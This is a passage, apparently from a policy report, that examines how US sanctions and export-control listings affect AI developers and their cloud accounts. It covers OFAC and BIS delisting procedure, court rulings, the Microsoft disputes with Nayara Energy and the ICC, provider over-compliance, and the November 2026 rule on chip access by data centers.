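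The government has two main reasons for secrecy. The export act protects information gathered during licensing and enforcement, and a detailed explanation could expose an intelligence source or show a company which of its activities the government had missed. These concerns are serious when a company actually works for a foreign military. But BIS, like a cloud provider, could often disclose the type of conduct, its approximate date and any public evidence without revealing how it learned the rest.

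To act quickly, BIS relies on an exemption in the export act that lets it change the list without advance notice or public comment. A company warned in advance could stockpile chips or buy them through a front company before the restrictions began. This is a better argument than the one BIS gave when it rejected advance notice in 2008, but it applies only until the listing takes effect. After that, a full explanation could no longer help the company stockpile, and secrecy would be the only possible reason left to withhold it.

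Moloney proposes that BIS give each listed company a factual explanation, like the letters foreign investors have received since *Ralls*. She also proposes that BIS cite the part of the export act it relies on, identify the agencies behind the decision, and report annually to Congress and the public. The factual explanation would help a developer most, because the developer has to respond to the facts behind the listing in its petition. The annual report would be more useful if it included the number of petitions, refusals and removals, and how long each took.

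She also suggests extending the review period to 60 days and hiring more staff. A 2022 Commerce directory listed only three people working on the committee, although many others in the member agencies contribute. More staff might well shorten the wait. A 60-day limit would do little if BIS could still review a petition indefinitely before the period began and the agencies could still agree to postpone the vote. To be a real deadline, the limit would have to run from the day BIS received the petition, and BIS would have to give the company a written reason for any extension.

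## The US sanctions list: petitions, reasons and court review

A cloud provider can sometimes lawfully rent compute to a company on the Entity List. OFAC blocks the property of companies on the SDN List, so a provider needs a license to rent to them. But a company on the SDN List has better ways to challenge its listing than one on the Entity List. It can ask OFAC for some of the unclassified evidence, and a court can review the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act.

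### What a listing does to a cloud account

Blocked property still belongs to the listed person, but nobody may use, move or return it without OFAC's permission. A cloud provider would have to stop the customer's service and hold any prepaid credit. OFAC defines property broadly and includes intangible things, so the definition probably covers stored checkpoints and model weights. The developer could not download these, although customers often can after an ordinary termination.

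OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (eCFR) require the provider to report the block to OFAC within ten business days, describe the property and estimate its value. The provider must report the property again every year and keep records for ten years after the block ends. The reporting rules don't require it to send the customer a copy of these reports.

Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*, a guide for petitioners, describes the consequences of the Commerce Department's lists as much more limited.

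| | SDN List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Property blocked, dealings with Americans prohibited | License needed for specified goods, software and technology |
| Compute rented in a US data center | Prohibited without a license | Often lawful, with exceptions |
| Weights stored with a US provider | Probably frozen | Not frozen |
| American companies | Can be listed | Cannot be listed under the 2008 rule |
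| Companies at least half owned by listed ones | Blocked automatically | Not covered while the affiliates rule is suspended |
| Evidence | Some unclassified material on request | No right to see it |
| Court review | Ordinary review, though deferential | Very narrow |

The ownership rule could affect the start-up whose new investor held shares through an opaque fund. If someone on the SDN List owned the fund, and the fund owned half of the start-up, the provider would have to block the account, even though no official had considered the start-up. *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807*, a commentary on the petition rule, notes that a company blocked only because of its owner becomes unblocked, without an official decision, if the owner sells its stake entirely outside the United States. The start-up would still have to convince its provider that the sale was genuine.

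A listed developer can apply for a license for a particular transaction, such as retrieving its data. Applicants can ask to make their case orally, but OFAC warns that it rarely agrees. OFAC can also reconsider a refusal if there are new facts. A license would not take the developer off the list, but it could save the developer's model weights while a petition was pending.

### The two grounds for removal

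Under section 501.807 of OFAC's regulations, anyone filing a delisting petition, a written request to leave the list, must argue that the sanction had an insufficient basis, that the circumstances behind it no longer apply, or both.

For the first ground, OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* requires evidence that existed before the sanction. Suppose OFAC accuses an AI developer of supplying surveillance software to a sanctioned police force. The developer could produce records showing that the buyer was a different agency, or that the developer had ended the contract before OFAC listed it. If the developer ended the contract after the listing, it would have to rely on the second ground.

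OFAC may remove a person from the list because they resigned before being sanctioned, but it may dispute whether they really left. In *Goetz v. Gacki* (2025), the federal district court in Washington recounted that OFAC had listed the gold trader Alain Goetz in March 2022, although he had "nominally stepped down" from leading his Ugandan refinery. OFAC believed the refinery had bought gold from areas controlled by armed groups. Goetz filed two petitions.

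Changed circumstances must concern the reason for the listing. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke advises in *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) that a new board or compliance team may not be enough unless the petitioner connects it to the original conduct. Proving that it had cut off the police force's access would therefore help the developer in the example more than hiring an ethics officer.

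A petitioner can also propose a reorganization or resignations, but OFAC does not accept a proposal in place of an actual change. In 2018 it agreed to delist the Russian companies EN+, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo in return for far-reaching changes to their governance, according to Global Sanctions. A developer should talk to OFAC before making such changes, because selling assets to the wrong buyer can itself lead to sanctions.

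A petitioner must answer every basis for its listing. If OFAC listed an AI developer both for helping a sanctioned police force and for being under a sanctioned person's control, disproving only one accusation would not get it removed from the list.

### The portal and the review

Petitioners used to email petitions to OFAC in any format, and OFAC replied with rounds of questions. On June 29, 2026, OFAC opened an online Reconsideration Portal where petitioners answer many of these questions at the start (OFAC 2026). Petitioners could still use email, but OFAC planned to phase it out.

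OFAC estimates that its *Reconsideration Request Form* takes about an hour to complete, which seems realistic only for someone with the answers ready. A company must identify all its shareholders, directors and subsidiaries, and describe its business and property. An individual must list five years of addresses, jobs and income, as well as bank accounts and any contact with other listed people. Leaving out requested information can lead to denial.

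Global Sanctions describes the stages that follow:

1. OFAC aims to check within seven to ten business days that the petition is complete, then issues a petition number.
2. It reinvestigates the case and may consult other agencies.
3. It may send questionnaires, typically the first within 90 days. Missing a deadline to answer can lead to denial.
4. It grants or denies the petition in writing. If it grants the petition, it publishes the removal.

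The petitioner can ask for a meeting, but OFAC can refuse. No independent reviewer decides the petition. OFAC decides petitions against its own designations, and the State Department decides petitions against its own, although those still go through OFAC (Curtis, *OFAC Launches Reconsideration Portal and Publishes New Guidance to Streamline Delisting Petitions*, 2026).

The regulation requires a written decision but does not specify what it must contain. According to *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, OFAC explains its basis when it denies a petition. The Administrative Procedure Act also generally requires agencies to state briefly their grounds for denying a request, but the export act exempts the Entity List from that requirement.

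A refused petitioner can apply again but must present new arguments or evidence. OFAC (2026) warned in FAQ 1261, published with the portal, that it may otherwise deny the petition by referring to its earlier decision. The rule saves OFAC from repeating its work, but it is harsh on a petitioner who did not know enough to argue the case properly the first time. The reasons for the first denial may help such a petitioner.

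### What the courtesy document reveals

Listed persons can use the portal to request a "courtesy document" about the unclassified evidence behind their listing, but they must do so separately from the petition. OFAC's *Best Practices for Delisting Petitions* also allows them to request one about the evidence behind a denial.

OFAC describes the document as a redacted list of sources. This is less than a statement of reasons, which is a written explanation specific enough for the customer to answer. If the list cited a newspaper article about the police contract, the developer could look up the article and deny or explain what it reported. But it might not know which parts OFAC believed or what OFAC inferred from them.

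Troutman expects the courtesy document to contain little useful information in most cases and thinks OFAC's questionnaires are a better guide to the agency's concerns. But petitioners receive these after they file. A petitioner can also request the fuller record under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, though Troutman cautions that asking for a courtesy document may complicate that request.

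A developer should therefore usually try to get the evidence before writing its petition, unless it already knows what the dispute is about, although this adds delay. If OFAC relied mainly on secret intelligence, neither request may produce much. Morgan Lewis suggests that petitioners in this position concentrate on changed circumstances and public information. That is sensible advice unless the company has nothing to change, which may be true of an innocent one.

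### Waiting times and outcomes

OFAC has no deadline for deciding a petition. Final decisions often take well over a year and sometimes several, according to Troutman. The portal may reduce early correspondence, but it doesn't shorten consultations with other agencies or the review of classified evidence. Curtis reports a significant backlog at the Treasury and the State Department, and says some petitioners have sued to prompt action on their petitions.

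Such lawsuits used to be less common. In an interview with the sanctions lawyer Erich Ferrari, published by Torres Trade Law, Olga Torres recalled that suing OFAC had once been "a bit of a taboo". A court can order an agency to decide after an unreasonable delay, but it will not normally tell the agency what to decide, so the agency may deny the petition soon after the petitioner wins the lawsuit.

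OFAC expects about 300 people and companies a year to use the portal and to spend three hours each on it, three times as long as the form suggests (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, 2026). Both figures are forecasts, as is the Commerce Department's estimate for the Entity List.

One commenter on the portal asked OFAC to publish statistics on outcomes and to give petitioners the evidence at the start. In *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, a filing with the White House budget office, OFAC replied that technology and budget limits kept it from adopting every suggestion. It gave the example of a tool for tracking several petitions at once, which should cost much more than counting how many petitions it grants.

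The number of names OFAC removes does not show how often petitions succeed, because OFAC also removes names on its own initiative. The Treasury Department described one such group of removals, in which OFAC consulted other agencies about each entry. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says* (2025) reports that Justyna Gudzowska, a former official, said OFAC had historically "always fought back" against petitions, including in court, and had often won. Her impression is informed, but it does not establish a petitioner's odds of success.

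### What courts have required

Two American charities won the most useful rulings on notice and reasons. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case of an Oregon charity linked to a larger Saudi one. OFAC froze the Oregon charity's assets in February 2004 and designated it as a supporter of terrorism that September.

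The court applied the Mathews test and found that OFAC had violated due process in two ways. OFAC had given the charity timely notice of only one of its three reasons. It had also used classified evidence without trying to reduce the unfairness, for example by preparing an unclassified summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance. The court allowed OFAC to refuse such steps when they would endanger national security.

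The charity stayed on the list anyway. The judges had seen the classified evidence and concluded that better procedure would not have changed the result, so they called the violations harmless. An AI developer could likewise prove that OFAC treated it unfairly and still remain blocked.

In *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009), a federal judge in Ohio held that OFAC had not adequately explained its accusations against a charity or given it a meaningful chance to answer them. OFAC had frozen the charity's assets in February 2006 while it investigated, and they were still frozen three and a half years later without a final designation. A freeze during an investigation can do as much damage as a listing, and a start-up would be unlikely to survive one that long.

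Both courts also held that freezing an American organization's assets was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant. Judges in Washington, D.C., have disagreed, so a developer's chances may depend on where it sues.

Fernando Zevallos, the Peruvian founder of an airline, had been on the government's list of drug traffickers since 2004 and asked OFAC to remove him. OFAC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Zevallos v. Obama* (2015). The court asked only whether OFAC had acted reasonably and had enough evidence, not whether the judges would have reached the same conclusion. It also rejected Zevallos's due process claim.

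Even a successful challenge normally leads only to a new decision or removal from the list. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages, so a developer could not use it to recover the cost of a failed training run.

### Tornado Cash

OFAC's sanctions on Tornado Cash show how being listed can affect software developers. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users to hide who paid whom. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that execute automatically. OFAC listed it on August 8, 2022, saying criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

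GitHub took down the project's code and suspended contributors' accounts, including that of Roman Semenov, a co-founder whom OFAC did not list until a year later. In September 2022 OFAC clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it that month in read-only form. The developers therefore got a partial correction within weeks through general guidance and a private company's decision, rather than through a petition.

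Removing the listing took much longer. Six Tornado Cash users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and lost in the district court. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law let the government block property, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025, more than two and a half years after the designation, but kept Semenov on it.

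The ruling was about the limits of the sanctions law, so the court did not decide whether OFAC had given enough notice or reasons. The ruling would probably not help a developer that keeps its model on rented servers, since that developer controls who can use the model. A developer that has released its weights for anyone to download could more plausibly rely on it, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But even if a court accepted that argument for the copies, OFAC could still list the company and block its cloud account.

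### False name matches

Many people who have trouble with the SDN List are not on it. Firms check customers' names against the list, and software that allows for different spellings will flag some innocent people. OFAC (2024) calls such a match a "false hit".

Most alerts can be wrong even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are on the list. Its software catches all ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The provider then gets about 1,010 alerts, and only 1 percent are correct. If its staff check birth dates and registration numbers and clear 95 percent of the false matches, about 50 innocent customers remain flagged. A provider that suspends accounts before making these checks would wrongly suspend about 950 more customers.

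These checks depend on the quality of the list. The Treasury Department concedes that some older entries lack identifying details that new ones routinely include, and it has been adding details such as birth dates and nationalities.

Someone a firm has mistaken for a listed person cannot use the petition process. In FAQ 1261, OFAC directs such people to its Compliance Hotline. According to Curtis, however, a company affected by an error in the list itself, such as an entry with another company's tax number, can petition OFAC to correct it.

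The hotline may help establish that the customer is not the listed person, but the provider still decides whether to restore the account. If the provider has blocked property by mistake, section 501.806 sets out how the provider can correct this: it must explain the error to OFAC and ask for permission to release the property. The customer can apply for a license, but persuading the provider to make that request is probably quicker.

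OFAC's paperwork estimates suggest how much of this work private firms do. The agency expects about 60,000 reports of rejected transactions and nearly 59,000 of blocked property a year, compared with 300 petitioners. Most of these reports may well be correct, but OFAC does not say how many involve false matches. A provider that declines to open an account may not appear in the figures.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

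Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. The dealer ran a credit check, and TransUnion, a credit bureau, reported that his name matched one on OFAC's sanctions list. The dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although an appeals court had ruled against it over the same product the year before.

Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. He represented 8,185 people whose files carried such alerts. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit reduced the total to about $40 million.

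The Supreme Court narrowed the case further in 2021, holding by five votes to four that a person must have suffered concrete harm to sue in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses alerts about 1,853 members of the class during the period in question, and the Court compared this to defamation. The other 6,332 could not recover damages because TransUnion had kept their alerts in its own files, which the Court likened to a defamatory letter that the writer never sends. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given consumers a right to accurate files and that TransUnion had violated it.

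A cloud customer suspended because of a false match could easily show concrete harm. An alert that a provider kept to itself and never acted on would be closer to the 6,332 files. If providers shared alerts with one another, as some proposals for screening compute customers suggest, the customer would be in a position more like that of the 1,853.

A start-up suspended because its founder shares a listed person's name may struggle to find a law that applies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects individuals against inaccurate consumer reports, but it does not generally cover reports about companies, or a provider that checks its own customer records against a public list. The start-up would usually have to rely on its contract, which may allow the provider to suspend it on reasonable suspicion alone. The founder can send the provider a passport and the company's registration papers, ask it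 to compare them with the full list entry, and keep its written confirmation in case another provider's software finds the same match.

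## Microsoft and Nayara Energy: a provider acting on another government's sanctions

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, days after the European Union sanctioned it. The dispute was about whether European sanctions required an American company to stop serving an Indian one, not whether Microsoft had identified the right company. Microsoft restored the services about eight days later, before any court had ruled on that question. An AI developer that rents compute from an American provider could face the same problem if a third country sanctioned it.

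### From the sanctions to the restoration

The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18 in its 18th package of measures against Russia. The Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025). An investment group with a Russian co-owner held another 49.13 percent, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports. Nayara had about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

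Microsoft halted its services to Nayara on Tuesday, July 22, according to unnamed sources cited by Business Recorder. Employees could not use their Outlook email or Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licenses in full. It turned to the Indian internet company Rediff for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. This let staff email one another again but did not restore access to the data Microsoft still held.

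Nayara made the dispute public on July 28 and asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume service. It said Microsoft had acted "without prior notice, consultation or recourse", relying only on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft declined to comment at the time, so Nayara is the only source for the claim that Microsoft gave no warning.

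EU sanctions generally bind European citizens and companies, and anyone else for business done at least partly in the EU. Microsoft has European subsidiaries and data centers, but it is unclear whether any of them helped serve Nayara. If they did, EU law may have covered at least part of the service. If everything ran from India or the United States, Nayara had the better argument that EU law did not apply.

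Nobody appeared for Microsoft at the first hearing, also on July 28. According to the order in Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), Nayara's lawyers went through the contract with Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav and asked him to keep the services running in the meantime. He did not grant this, but told Nayara to deliver notice to Microsoft by the next day and set another hearing for July 30.

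Microsoft restored the services just before that hearing, and Nayara confirmed that its data was intact, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking with the EU "towards service continuity", as Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reported.

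Nayara was still in trouble. It had cut production because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Even if Nayara had sued for damages, it would have struggled to separate the losses Microsoft caused from those caused by other companies reacting to the same sanctions.

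### A case closed without a ruling

The Delhi High Court closed Nayara's case on July 30 without deciding who was right, although Nayara later said that the court had disposed of its petition "in favour of Nayara Energy". In his order, which is on the court's website, the judge recorded that Nayara no longer needed urgent help but wanted the main case to continue. He closed it anyway, left "all rights and contentions" open and allowed Nayara to file again if necessary. He mentioned no settlement and awarded Nayara nothing for the days without service.

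A longer case might not have produced a public ruling on the sanctions either. Thyagarajan explains in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara had applied under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act. That section lets a court protect a party temporarily while arbitrators decide the underlying dispute, usually in private.

Nayara returned to the Delhi High Court a week later, and on August 6 the court changed its order so that Nayara could send Microsoft its grievances and Microsoft would have to address them. This let Nayara respond after Microsoft had acted, but the judge set no deadline and did not specify what a reply had to contain. Microsoft would also be judging a complaint about its own decision.

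The sanctions were still in force when Microsoft restored the services. Unless an exemption covered them, Microsoft either had suspended them without needing to or was now breaking EU law. It may have changed its reading of the law, or European officials may have reassured it. The lawsuit may also have made refusal more expensive than it had seemed on July 22. The timing fits that last explanation, but Microsoft was also in talks with the EU, which fits the first two.

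### The prosecutor's email account

A few months earlier, Microsoft had faced a different legal problem with the International Criminal Court (ICC). On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. US law plainly bound Microsoft, but the United States had sanctioned Khan, not the court, which was Microsoft's customer.

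Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address, according to ICC staff cited in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report published on May 15. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to Quell's request for comment.

On May 28 Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the denial in June. These statements are compatible with the Associated Press report, because Microsoft denied cutting off the court but did not deny that Khan had lost his account. It also did not say who had disconnected him.

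Later accounts did not settle who disconnected Khan's account. *Europe's Growing Fear* (Satariano and Smialek, 2025), published in The New York Times, said Microsoft had "helped suspend" it. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told a British parliamentary committee that disconnecting Khan was the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's". One member objected that Khan had lost his account because Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. Milward replied "We did", then added that the ICC could switch its own users on and off (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

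Dataconomy's *Can Europe ever trust US tech again* (2025) reports that Microsoft did not close the email accounts of the next group of officials, four ICC judges whom Trump sanctioned in June 2025, and that it said it had changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations. The different outcomes suggest that the sanctions left Microsoft some room for judgment, or that it had become willing to accept more legal risk.

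The court no longer wanted to depend on Microsoft. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source product.

### Why a provider refuses in doubtful cases

Helping a sanctioned ICC official can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info. The rules are also vague. An advocate for the court said she and her colleagues asked themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" meant. Some organizations responded by avoiding the court altogether. Quell reports that employees of one American human rights group had stopped answering emails from court officials.

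A provider can over-comply in this way without any hostility to the customer. Suppose a provider earns $200,000 a year from a customer, and its lawyers see a 2 percent chance that sanctions forbid the service. If they do, the provider will face $20 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. All these figures are invented. The expected penalty for continuing is

0.02 × $20,000,000 = $400,000

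Refusing costs the provider only its $200,000 profit, so it refuses even though its lawyers think the service is 98 percent likely to be lawful. With these figures, it would serve the customer only if the chance of illegality were below 1 percent.

This calculation leaves out the customer's losses, nearly all of which standard cloud contracts let the provider ignore. If losing its account would cost the customer $5 million, the expected harm from wrongly refusing it is 98 percent of that, or $4.9 million.

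| Invented situation | Expected penalty for serving | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of illegality, no liability for refusing | $400,000 | $200,000 | Refuse |
| Official guidance lowers the chance to 0.5% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Serve |
| 2% chance, but $500,000 owed for a wrongful refusal | $400,000 | $690,000 | Serve |
| A license removes the risk | $0 | $200,000 | Serve |

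The provider could also pay for better legal advice. If a $50,000 opinion would settle the question, it is worth buying for a customer that brings in $200,000 in profit, because the provider would expect to keep $196,000 of that, but not for a customer that brings in $20,000. Small developers may therefore lose their accounts in cases where a large customer would get a careful review.

Refusing may still be right for the public. If a forbidden customer could do $1 billion of damage with the service, a 2 percent chance of that damage makes the expected harm $20 million, far more than the $4.9 million. If the possible damage is $100 million, the expected harm is $2 million, and refusing does more harm than it prevents. But the provider compares the penalty with its own profit, so it would refuse in both cases.

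Nayara and the ICC were unusual customers because refusing them service was risky for Microsoft. Nayara had senior lawyers and a large role in India's fuel supply, and the ICC dispute made European governments wonder whether they could rely on American software.

### Between two procedures

A sanctioned customer can challenge the sanction or the provider. Nayara could ask the EU to delist it or sue in the EU's courts, which would decide whether the EU had good grounds to sanction it. It could also bring a contract claim against Microsoft, and the court would decide whether the agreement allowed Microsoft to suspend service. Neither challenge would necessarily settle whether the sanctions required Microsoft to cut off Nayara's email, the question that mattered most to Nayara in July.

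A customer could therefore lose both cases even if the provider did not have to refuse it service. The sanction might be justified, and the contract might let the provider suspend service whenever it reasonably fears legal liability, as Amazon's standard terms do. If the contract allowed suspension only when the law required it, the provider would have to prove that the law did.

Officials have little reason to settle the matter. The EU could tell Nayara that it had sanctioned the refiner but had never told Microsoft to close any mailboxes, and Microsoft could point to the sanctions. Dutch members of parliament asked whether Microsoft had resisted an American order to cut off Khan. Replying for the government in *Beantwoording vragen van de leden Bontenbal, Krul en Boswijk (CDA)*, Veldkamp and van Marum (2025) said that American companies must themselves weigh how to handle their country's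 sanctions. They would neither confirm nor deny the report about Khan's account. According to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025), the British government thought it inappropriate to comment because it understood that Microsoft had denied blocking the account.

Neither government had imposed the sanctions, so neither could have told Microsoft with authority what the sanctions meant. But the replies show how hard it can be for outsiders, and perhaps for the customer, to find out who made a decision. Khan was in a weaker position than Nayara because his employer held the contract. If the employer and the provider each say the other made the decision, the person who lost the account does not know whom to ask for a review.

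### What a license, guidance or a court order can fix

A license from the sanctioning government is the safest option for a provider, because it makes a specified service lawful. But it doesn't require the provider to offer that service. It also covers only the issuing government's law, so an American license would not have protected Microsoft from a European penalty for serving Nayara. Licenses also take time, and a customer whose business has stopped may fail before one is issued.

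Official guidance can help many customers at once. After OFAC explained in 2022 that Americans could still publish Tornado Cash's code, GitHub put it back online. Guidance works best on questions that many providers share, such as whether a company may keep its account when the government sanctions one of its employees. If it may, providers could disable only that employee's login. Guidance is less useful when the answer depends on private facts, such as which Microsoft subsidiary served Nayara.

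The Dutch government has tried a less formal approach. Veldkamp and van Marum told parliament that they were holding confidential talks with companies to prevent over-compliance with the ICC sanctions. Such talks may reassure a provider, but they give its customer nothing to cite in an appeal, and the Dutch government cannot promise that American prosecutors will agree with what it tells companies.

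A court order can go further and compel a provider to serve a customer. But if EU law did forbid the service, an Indian order would have given Microsoft conflicting duties, and European authorities might not have accepted the order as an excuse. A court in the country that imposed the sanctions can remove the legal risk more reliably. Eric Iverson, an American lawyer at the ICC, sued the Trump administration and won temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025. Quell notes that other Americans at the court would have to bring their own cases to get the same protection.

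Microsoft has offered to take on some of this litigation. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it pledged to resist any American order to shut down its cloud operations in Europe, and Milward told the British committee that the company would defend government customers in US courts. A provider is well placed to bring such a case because it knows what service it supplies and can afford the lawyers. But the commitment Milward described was to governments, so an ordinary AI developer would have to negotiate its own.

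## The November 2026 chip rule: customers judged by data centers

Nayara was on a published sanctions list, so it at least knew which government to complain to. The US rule on AI chips that took effect on November 19, 2026 describes a kind of customer without naming any, so companies that run data centers abroad must work out which of their customers fit. If a data center wrongly treats a developer as Chinese-owned, the developer can lose its computing power without any official having considered its case.

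### What needs a license

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

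The rule regulates chips because BIS still generally treats rented computing power as a service, not an export. BIS took that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. Chips that stay in the United States appear to fall outside the rule, because nobody exports them.

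If a data center starts serving Chinese customers only after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer still needs a license. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale of the chips.

Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days, until February 17, 2027. By then they must hold a license, not just have applied for one, or "face future export restrictions". The export regulations give BIS up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and some delays don't count toward that limit. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore still miss the deadline through no fault of its own. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind open to challenge.

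BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to argue about who owns it. A company training language models presumably would not qualify. But a data center usually can't see what a customer's code does, so it would have to rely largely on the customer's description.

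BIS will review license applications case by case, which is better for customers than the presumption of denial that many companies on the Entity List face. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets the same presumption for physical shipments to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese-owned developer may therefore have a better chance of renting chips in Malaysia than of buying the same chips to use there.

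### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing power is "significant" under the rule if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. US export rules work out a chip's TPP from its highest theoretical speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value

Multiplying a pair of numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. The score accounts for the number of bits because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers and would otherwise score higher just for using them.

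Nvidia's H100, a chip that cloud providers commonly rent out, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications. That figure leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the export rules ignore. The calculation is then

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

About 760 H100s are therefore enough. Nvidia's newer B200 scores roughly 36,000, so about 330 of those would be enough. At the $2.50 per chip per hour assumed earlier, 760 H100s cost about $45,600 a day. That is expensive for a start-up, but 760 chips is far fewer than the tens of thousands in the data centers used for the most advanced models.

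The threshold is also low compared with a limit in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. One exception in that rule covered shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to each recipient, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm. That is about 1,700 H100s. A customer could reach the new limit with fewer than half as many chips, although the old limit counted chips shipped to a buyer and the new one counts computing power available to a data center's customers.

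TPP measures speed, not the amount of computing done. A customer that rents 760 H100s for one day has access to more TPP than one that rents 700 for a year, even though the second does over 300 times as much computing. Operators will want BIS to explain how it counts short rentals.

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as a single system. An operator with five linked sites therefore has one allowance for all of them.

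It is less clear whether the operator must add its customers together. BIS refers to "an entity" in one part of its explanation and "companies" in another. The table shows why this matters. It uses H100s and assumes that the operator regards all the listed customers as Chinese-owned.

| Customers | Chips | Total TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One start-up | 256 | 4.1 million | No |
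| Three start-ups with 256 each | 768 | 12.2 million | Only if BIS adds customers together |
| One larger developer | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The same developer after a cut | 750 | 11.9 million | No |

If BIS adds customers together, a start-up could lose its account because of what other customers rent. An operator that already serves two such start-ups might turn away a third, even if it was harmless. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate from the rest, and suggests that industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS calculates the totals.

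### A Singapore developer taken for a Chinese one

Suppose a Singapore company trains language models on 800 H100s that it rents from a Malaysian operator. A Hong Kong firm held most of the developer's shares until 2025, when the two founders, who live in Singapore, bought the firm out. A commercial database of company ownership still lists the Hong Kong firm as the parent. In December 2026 the operator finds this entry, counts the developer as Chinese-owned and says it will end the service before February 17.

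The operator has some reason for caution. Export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so the operator can't ignore the database. The developer's address doesn't settle the question either, because the rule is meant to cover cases like a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, had already stressed that shipping advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company requires a license wherever the company is.

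The ownership checks are also broader than the license requirement. Whether a license is required depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but BIS expects data centers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the countries concerned. A Hong Kong fund with a 10 percent stake would come up in the check, although a stake that small would not normally make it the parent. A careless operator might see the stake and wrongly conclude that a license is required.

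To answer the operator, the developer would need several kinds of evidence:

- an official extract from Singapore's company register, to show who holds the shares now;
- the sale contract and bank records, to show that the founders really paid for the shares;
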